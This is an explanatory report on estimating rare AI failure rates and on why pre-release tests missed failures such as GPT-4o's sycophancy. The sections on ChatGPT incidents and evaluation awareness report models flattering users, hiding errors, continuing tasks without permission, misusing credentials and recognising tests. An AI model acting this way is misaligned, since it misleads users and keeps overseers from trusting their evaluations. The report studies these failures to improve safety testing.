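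In one example with a small model, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the second group was only about eight times as large as the first. They chose this example because its error was large, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the line can be badly wrong even when extrapolated to a group not much larger than the one it was fitted to.

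Jones and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since most of their forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's mathematics explains how both can happen. Even if the scores follow a straight line, random variation in the top ten tends to make the fitted line slightly too steep, which raises the forecasts. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test sample lacks a rare but risky kind of prompt, the forecast tends to be too low.

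Suppose ordinary prompts follow the line in the earlier example, but one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none that use the trick. The line will then describe only ordinary prompts and give a success rate of about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. But about five of those 100,000 prompts will use the trick, so the riskiest will succeed at least 90% of the time.

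A better curve would not help, because the scores of ordinary prompts don't show whether the trick exists. A larger sample would help only if it included the trick. Jones and colleagues may have largely avoided this problem because one model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instructions, so the prompts probably varied less than those from thousands of users would.

### Training a model to fail predictably

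Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model so that the line fits it. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small group and a large one. They fit a line to the riskiest prompts in the small group, compare it with the riskiest prompts in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When the researchers trained the model without a safeguard against this problem, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower the prompt's risk score.

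With that safeguard, the training reduced the squared error of the password forecasts by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an AI agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training to perform better. The new training did better than ordinary training only after the researchers also corrected both sets of forecasts for their average bias.

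Results on the toxic WildChat prompts were more modest. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of prompts not used in training. With an improvement of that size, a forecast 60 times too low would still be about 10 times too low.

The method also requires a large set of prompts that already includes the rare kinds. A developer who has such a set can test the model on it directly, so the training is mainly useful if the developer will later need many forecasts from small samples. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new prompts only of the kinds used in training, so they have not shown that a model trained to be predictable on known tricks will be predictable on a new one.

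Training a model against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked about 8,000 longer replies from a version of the experiment with a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. This is reassuring for the password game, but a developer would need a similar check for every failure it trained the model to avoid.

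### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Ordinary prompts can also produce rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They first collected each model's single answer to each request when it always chose the most likely next word, then generated 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

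| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on a single try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the grader, which is another language model. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if none did. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the grader wrongly flagged safe answers less often than that, at least for those models.

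A single try can also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored the same on one try but differently on 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) similarly found that models with comparable scores on a few tries per prompt could have quite different failure rates when tested repeatedly.

Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, the method of running failure-prone cases more often and then scaling down the results. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal calculations that makes refusals less likely. They generate k answers from this version and calculate:

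estimated probability of harm = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_kh_k) / k

Here h is 1 if the grader labels an answer harmful and 0 if not. The weight w is the probability that the real model gives that exact answer, divided by the probability that the unsafe version does.

Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The real model's estimated rate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one harmful answer in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 250 harmful ones, while a sample of 500 from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing none.

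The unsafe version must not differ too much from the real model. If it gives harmful answers that the real model would almost never give, those answers will have weights close to zero, and the estimate will depend on a few lucky samples. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models or switch back to the real one after the first few words, and they choose the settings by testing them on some of the requests.

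The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also produces much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, but nobody has checked those against direct sampling.

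An accurate estimate of the failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a similar prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the rewording that produced the highest estimate. A developer who tested only the original would have concluded that the risk was negligible.

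To forecast the risk from new prompts, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of the rewordings and used the results to predict the riskiest among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also had other rewordings in the first. The risk from a request on a new subject would be harder to predict.

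The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to longer conversations, but this would require a realistic simulation of the user.

### Searching for rare inputs

Importance sampling can also cover rare prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose inputs more likely to trigger a particular output and then reweighted the results. They used three very small language models and counted one specific next word, or piece of a word, as the failure. Its probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs of each of eight types.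 They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. But it requires the exact probability of every input. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they had built the inputs from random words, whereas nobody knows the probability that a real user will type a particular paragraph.

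The method also needs to find at least one input that causes the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, so the method gives an estimate of zero. This error is dangerous because a model that never fails would also get an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten passes the first level of risk, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on for eight levels, the final event has a probability of one in 100 million. The initial sample therefore doesn't have to contain the event. They apply this to the model's internal calculations, so they don't have to find a text that triggers the failure. Their method has to assume a shape for the distribution of these internal values, and a wrong assumption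 would bias the estimate.

Parulekar and Liu's method usually did better than an earlier internal method if overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could do better if underestimates were much worse than overestimates, as they would be for a catastrophic failure. These results all come from the same small models, and predicting one word is far simpler than predicting whether an AI agent will sabotage a long task.

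### Attackers who adapt and uses that don't exist yet

Each of these methods treats something about the prompts as fixed. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Angell's estimates apply to the prompts the researchers chose, and Wu and Hilton's apply to inputs with known probabilities. But people who attack a model change the wording after a refusal and try again, so their prompts don't come from a fixed source. Jones and colleagues explicitly limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt in this way.

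Attackers also share tricks that work. If one prompt in 100 million uses a particular trick, ten billion prompts will include it about 100 times. If someone posts the trick online and its share rises to one in 100,000, ten billion prompts will include it about 100,000 times. The model hasn't changed, so no measurement of it before release could have predicted the increase.

New uses cause a similar problem without any attacker. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, the developer has no record of what people will ask it to do with them. Prompts from older uses aren't a reliable substitute, even if they look similar overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest prompts, if the number of uses is large enough.

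They also tried a deliberate mismatch in the password game, fitting the line only to the mildest prompts and using it to forecast the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training the model with the same mismatch reduced the error about as much as before, but the researchers needed examples of the later prompts, which a developer wouldn't have for a use that doesn't exist yet.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive. A method that could estimate extremely small probabilities might then detect a model that behaves well in tests but would do something catastrophic after release. The estimate would not be a failure rate after release, because real users would send a very different mix of inputs. Current methods are also far from able to produce such an estimate for a large model.

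Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, using the riskiest prompts in live traffic to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The forecast could then reflect a new use soon after people began sending prompts for it. It would still miss a trick that nobody had tried, which might work on an attacker's first attempt.

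## Why did pre-release tests miss failures that users later met?

Some failures reach users even though they are not rare. In the four cases below, a language model or a product built on one became noticeably worse, or at least stranger, after its developer had tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong. But each company was explaining its own mistakes, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

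### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

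OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced employees tried the model by hand. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

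The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts.

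The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the update for up to five days.

OpenAI now says it was wrong to overrule the testers, but their warning was vague. They were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's account also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

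The A/B test failed even though it was close to an operational test. Real users brought their own questions, so the mix of use was about right. But OpenAI judged the model by signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it, and people may well give a thumbs-up to flattery. The update had also added a training reward based on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on something it had trained the model to obtain. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they approved of better answers or of flattery.

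OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to produce the sycophancy. That may explain where the behaviour came from, but not why the tests missed it, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it.

### Server faults at Anthropic

Users reach a language model through a service that includes the servers that run the model, the software that sends each request to a server, and the code that turns the model's calculations into words. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in these parts of the service that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

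The longest-lasting fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than you would expect from the overall percentages.

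A second fault, from August 25 to September 2, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear. Claude might insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or make a syntax error in code.

The last fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the most likely ones. The fault sometimes excluded the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom, which also hid the compiler fault. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report written at the time, reports that the resulting problem affected Claude Haiku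 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later found that it had also affected a third model, and fixed that on September 12.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer can contain a strange token and still get full marks. Another is that Anthropic wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live service. Testing a correctly configured server can't reveal that some requests are going to misconfigured ones.

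Testing the live service would have helped only if the tests were sensitive enough. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question test through it in mid-August, about four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had answered all four incorrectly, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, a change that chance could easily hide. In the worst hour, about 80 of the 500 questions would have gone to the wrong servers.

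User complaints slowly led Anthropic to the three faults. The faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

Anthropic mainly responded by writing more sensitive tests and running them in more places, including on the live service. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this missed the point and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test is a more direct way to find a broken component than a drop in a model's evaluation score. But the compiler fault appeared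 or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a unit test could have missed it too.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained again the following spring, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces those complaints to three changes. This time the company had altered the product around the model, and the service that supplied Claude to other companies' software was unaffected.

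On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change. The tests had correctly predicted that quality would fall, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether they underestimated the drop or the company underestimated how much users would mind it.

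A change on March 26 was supposed to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. It was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

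The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic employees' own use of the product. Testers could encounter it only if they left a session idle for at least an hour. Employees' versions also differed from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the bug was fixed on April 10.

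The last change, on April 16, instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

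A drop that small is hard to detect even with the right test. Suppose the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 67%. A developer comparing two independent sets of tasks would need about 3,800 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction would require fewer, but still more than the few dozen an employee might try by hand.

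### A habit that nobody was counting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI found this in November only because users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar had led to a check of its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked colleagues to include them. The increase didn't seem alarming, so the company left it alone.

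Mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins became even more common after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, the reward meant to encourage this personality had tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, possibly because OpenAI reused some of the model's writing as training data.

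OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees testing that model by hand in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. By then, the habit had lasted for about half a year and several models.

The increasing use of the word "goblin" is hardly a serious failure, but it shows how much depends on what a developer decides to count. Williams and colleagues say calculator hacking, which also began with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new form of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT during the GPT-5 series. They designed their audit to look for misbehaviour. It would have caught calculator hacking, but using one harmless word more often doesn't obviously count as misbehaviour.

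### What the tests were missing

The table gives the main reason for each failure. Its dates show how long the faulty version was in use, not how long any one person had trouble.

| Failure | How long it lasted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Up to 5 days | Nobody measured it, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | About 30 days | The live service differed from the tested one |
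| Stray characters in Claude's answers | About 8 days | The live service differed from the tested one |
| Claude's likeliest words dropped | 10 to 17 days, depending on the model | The live service differed from the tested one |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 34 days | Tests showed a decline, and Anthropic accepted it |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 15 days | Tests lacked long-idle sessions, and staff used different versions |
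| Word limits in Claude Code | 4 days | The first set of tests was too narrow |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | About half a year | Nobody measured them before release, and OpenAI judged the first increase harmless |

These causes need different remedies. If nobody measured a behaviour, a larger sample won't help until someone adds a measurement. If the tests left out a condition, such as an hour's break, the developer needs to add cases that include it. The eye-screening software in Thailand had a similar gap, since its original test contained no unusable photographs. If the live service differs from the tested one, even a perfect set of questions can produce misleading results. Williams and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch also caused their worst forecast, which was for calculator hacking.

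In other cases, testers warn of a problem and the developer goes ahead anyway. Anthropic's choice to reduce Claude Code's reasoning is closer to this than to a failure of testing. Such decisions are not always mistakes, since a developer that never released anything a tester had doubts about might release very little.

These cases don't show what share of failures pre-release tests miss, because developers rarely publish how many failures their tests caught. The four failures described here would be half of the total if testing had caught four comparable ones, but only 1% if it had caught 396. The number missed is also uncertain, since a company is more likely to publish a long explanation of a failure when many customers have complained.

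Developers occasionally announce a problem they caught before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done, would continue with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

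That month OpenAI also disclosed six incidents from the training and evaluation of its models, in which models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). They were the company's first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

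When a test stops a release, nobody can check the forecast behind that decision, even with a complete list of caught failures. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so nobody can find out how often it would have deceived its users.

### Can a model recognise a test?

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In their accounts of the four cases, the developers don't blame this evaluation awareness. It more plausibly explains lying or sabotage than a habit of mentioning goblins, since a model might avoid misconduct when its situation looks like a test of its conduct.

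The term covers three things that are easy to confuse: a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use when asked, it may mention in its reasoning during a task that it could be in a test, and it may act differently as a result. Evidence that a model does one of these is weak evidence that it does the next.

Williams and colleagues measured the first two in GPT-5.2. They collected the model's transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, deployment simulations and traditional tests. They showed each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. Other automated monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will judge the answer.

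| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming here means secretly working against what the developer or user wants, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended.

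The detector labelled nearly every traditional test correctly, apparently from obvious clues. Its reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. So the detector may respond more to an exam-like format than to whether the model is actually being tested.

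The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because two of the ability tests consist of programming tasks that a model carries out with tools, while the real conversations exclude Codex sessions. Some of the gap could therefore come from the difference between coding and chatting. A fairer comparison would compare coding tests with real coding work. The simulations don't have this problem, since they used the same sort of ChatGPT conversations as real use, and the detector rated them almost equally real.

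Being able to recognise a test is a poor predictor of whether a model will mention it. The detector labelled at least 99.6% of the transcripts from each of the 15 scheming tests as tests, yet in eight of those tests GPT-5.2 never mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested. The 26.8% average comes almost entirely from one test, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. The model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of that test's transcripts, compared with about 2% of those from the other 14 tests combined. The test's name suggests that the task itself involved a safety evaluation, which could easily have led the model to mention being tested.

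A lack of remarks about being tested is also hard to interpret, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI's regular grader found such remarks in about 10 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.2 responses and about 2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have mistaken fewer real conversations for tests, or it may have made the same mistake without writing it down.

### Does recognition change the measured failure rate?

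Williams and colleagues write that models sometimes behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. Their evidence comes from monitors that read each model's reasoning and actions and rated how much this awareness influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, remarks about being tested had an average influence of 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real conversations. The average for metagaming, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use.

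Those differences are large, but they don't measure how much a model's belief that it is being tested changes its failure rate. The averages are higher in the tests partly because such reasoning occurs there much more often. A monitor's rating is also only a judgement about the model's written reasoning, and a model might write that it is probably in a test and then act as it would have anyway. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to run two versions of the same task that differ only in whether the model takes it for a test, and compare the failure rates.

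The distortion depends on how often recognition occurs and how much difference it makes. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model's behaviour could change because it recognises the test. Let g be its failure rate in those runs and f its failure rate in the rest. Then:

measured failure rate = ag + (1 − a)f

Suppose the model fails in 1% of runs of the sabotage test but never when it recognises the test (so g is 0), and that the runs are otherwise alike. If only the runs in which it mentions being tested count as recognition, a is 43.7% and the failure rate without recognition would be about 1.8%. If every run with metagaming counts, a is 96.5% and the rate would be about 28%.

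If the model recognised every test without saying so and never failed in one, the measured failure rate would be zero whatever the real rate was. The detector's near-perfect score suggests this could happen, but doesn't show that it does. The 1% in the example is also invented. The calculation shows only that the same test result could need a small correction or a very large one, depending on which kind of awareness affects behaviour.

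A model that recognizes a test could also fail more often than it would after release. It may be more likely to cheat if it reasons about how to satisfy a grader, and cheating is what a reward-hacking test measures. It might also take a harmful action because it assumes the scenario is fictional and nobody will be hurt. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by raising every measured failure rate by a standard amount.

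Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem because it starts from real conversations. All three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, so awareness should affect the forecast and the real rate about equally. The forecast can still be inaccurate, as it was for calculator hacking.

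## How accurately are failure rates measured after release?

Developers can check a forecast only by comparing it with a failure rate measured after release, which has its own errors. If a developer forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 responses and later measures 40, the forecast may have been too low or the measurement too high. Even a close match does not prove the forecast was right, since both figures could be wrong in the same way.

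### Who reports a device failure

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report, normally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

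The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate failure rates or compare devices. Many events go unreported, often nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. One report can also summarise many events, and several reports can describe the same one, so even the number of failures is uncertain.

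Surveys give some idea of how much goes unreported. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of surveys. Because the figures count people rather than events, someone who saw ten events and reported one would count as having reported. The share of events reported could therefore be even lower than these figures suggest.

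Recalls are another check, because a recalled device presumably had a problem that somebody noticed. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and European safety notices for 43 recalled AI devices and found nothing for 22. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. A company can also find a fault itself and recall the device before anyone is hurt.

Other reports arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Its headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes about 685,000 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Manufacturers definitely sent about 600,000 late, or 16% of those with usable dates. About 400,000 of these took more than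 six months, so a count of a device's failures made six months after they happened could have missed many of them. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the delay could badly distort the figures for some devices and hardly affect others.

Reports can also be misclassified. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse* summarises a study in which about 17% of events where a patient died were not classified as deaths. Some of these classifications may be correct, because the FDA wants a report classified as a death only if the device may have contributed to the death.

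In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on the products it regulates. The system was due to replace MAUDE in May, but the Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) suggests that the old database was still receiving updates after that. The new system is supposed to publish reports as they come in, but it will still miss problems that nobody reports.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

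Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports, one that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a home blood glucose monitor used with a phone. Babic and colleagues caution that these products aren't necessarily worse than the rest, since their makers may be more careful about reporting.

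Most AI devices have no reports. Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices (5.8%), and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar figure of 5.2%. Some of the other 94% or so have probably had failures that were never reported.

The reports that exist are often incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model can work well in one place and poorly in another, as the hospital studies showed.

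The descriptions don't always support the classification either. Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither description attributed the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The case was classified as an injury, but the manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Manufacturers and users can also disagree about whether a device failed. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events.

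Some AI failures would go unreported even if everyone were diligent. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease could still be healthy. The error is obvious only when someone looks at all 100 predictions together, but MAUDE collects reports one event at a time. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and they have no duty to report that.

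### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose a device generates 100 reports in a million uses one year and 200 reports in three million uses the next. The number of reports doubles, but the reported rate falls by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per 100,000 uses. Anyone who saw only the number of reports would think the device was getting worse.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 since. That is about nine times as many per year. But Reuters doesn't say how often surgeons used the system, and if they also used it nine times as often, the reported rate per operation would be unchanged. Lawsuits over two patients' strokes may also have prompted more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system,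 says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

Researchers sometimes have to guess the denominator of a failure rate. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examines 1,016 reports about magnetic rods implanted in children's spines. The manufacturer had not published the number of children with the rods, but another source gave a figure of 3,000 for 2019, and the researchers guessed that another 3,000 had received them since. That works out to about one report for every six children, or one for every twelve rods, since most of the children have two. If only 1,000 more children had received rods since 2019, the rate would be about one report for every four children.

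Even a good denominator doesn't correct for failures that nobody reports:

reported rate = true failure rate × share of failures reported

The share of failures that doctors report can differ greatly between similar devices. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* (Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan, 2025) discusses two kinds of implanted defibrillator, one with a lead under the skin and the other with a lead inside a vein. Both sometimes give patients a shock they don't need. Dividing MAUDE reports of these shocks by the number of devices distributed gives a rate of 3.5% for the first kind and 0.2% for the second, but a randomized trial and large registries found comparable rates. Monkhouse and colleagues suspect that doctors are more likely to involve the manufacturer when the unneeded shock comes from the first kind, which is less familiar. If the true rates are equal, doctors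 must be reporting about 17 times as large a share of the unneeded shocks from the first kind as from the second.

### How AI developers measure failures

A company that runs its own language model can avoid many of these problems because it knows how many responses the model has produced and can check a random sample without waiting for complaints. Williams and colleagues measured ChatGPT's failure rates this way, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

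Sampling still leaves some uncertainty when failures are rare. The measured rate of extremist content in GPT-5.1's responses was 2 per 100,000. In a sample of 200,000 responses, that would be four cases, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 5 per 100,000. Forecasts of 1 and 4 per 100,000 would both be compatible with that result.

Developers also learn about failures from user complaints, which is how Anthropic discovered that some of Claude's answers had become worse. Complaints can reveal a problem that no grader was looking for, but as with MAUDE reports, nobody knows what share of cases gets reported. Users are also unlikely to complain about false answers they believe or flattery they enjoy.

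Once a developer suspects a problem, investigating it sometimes produces a very precise figure. Anthropic, for example, found that 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour. But this is the share of requests exposed to the fault, not the share that got a bad answer.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 responses are real failures, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That adds about 100 false alarms, so the grader reports about 110 failures per 100,000 responses. This is 11 times the true rate, even though the grader judges 99.9% of responses correctly.

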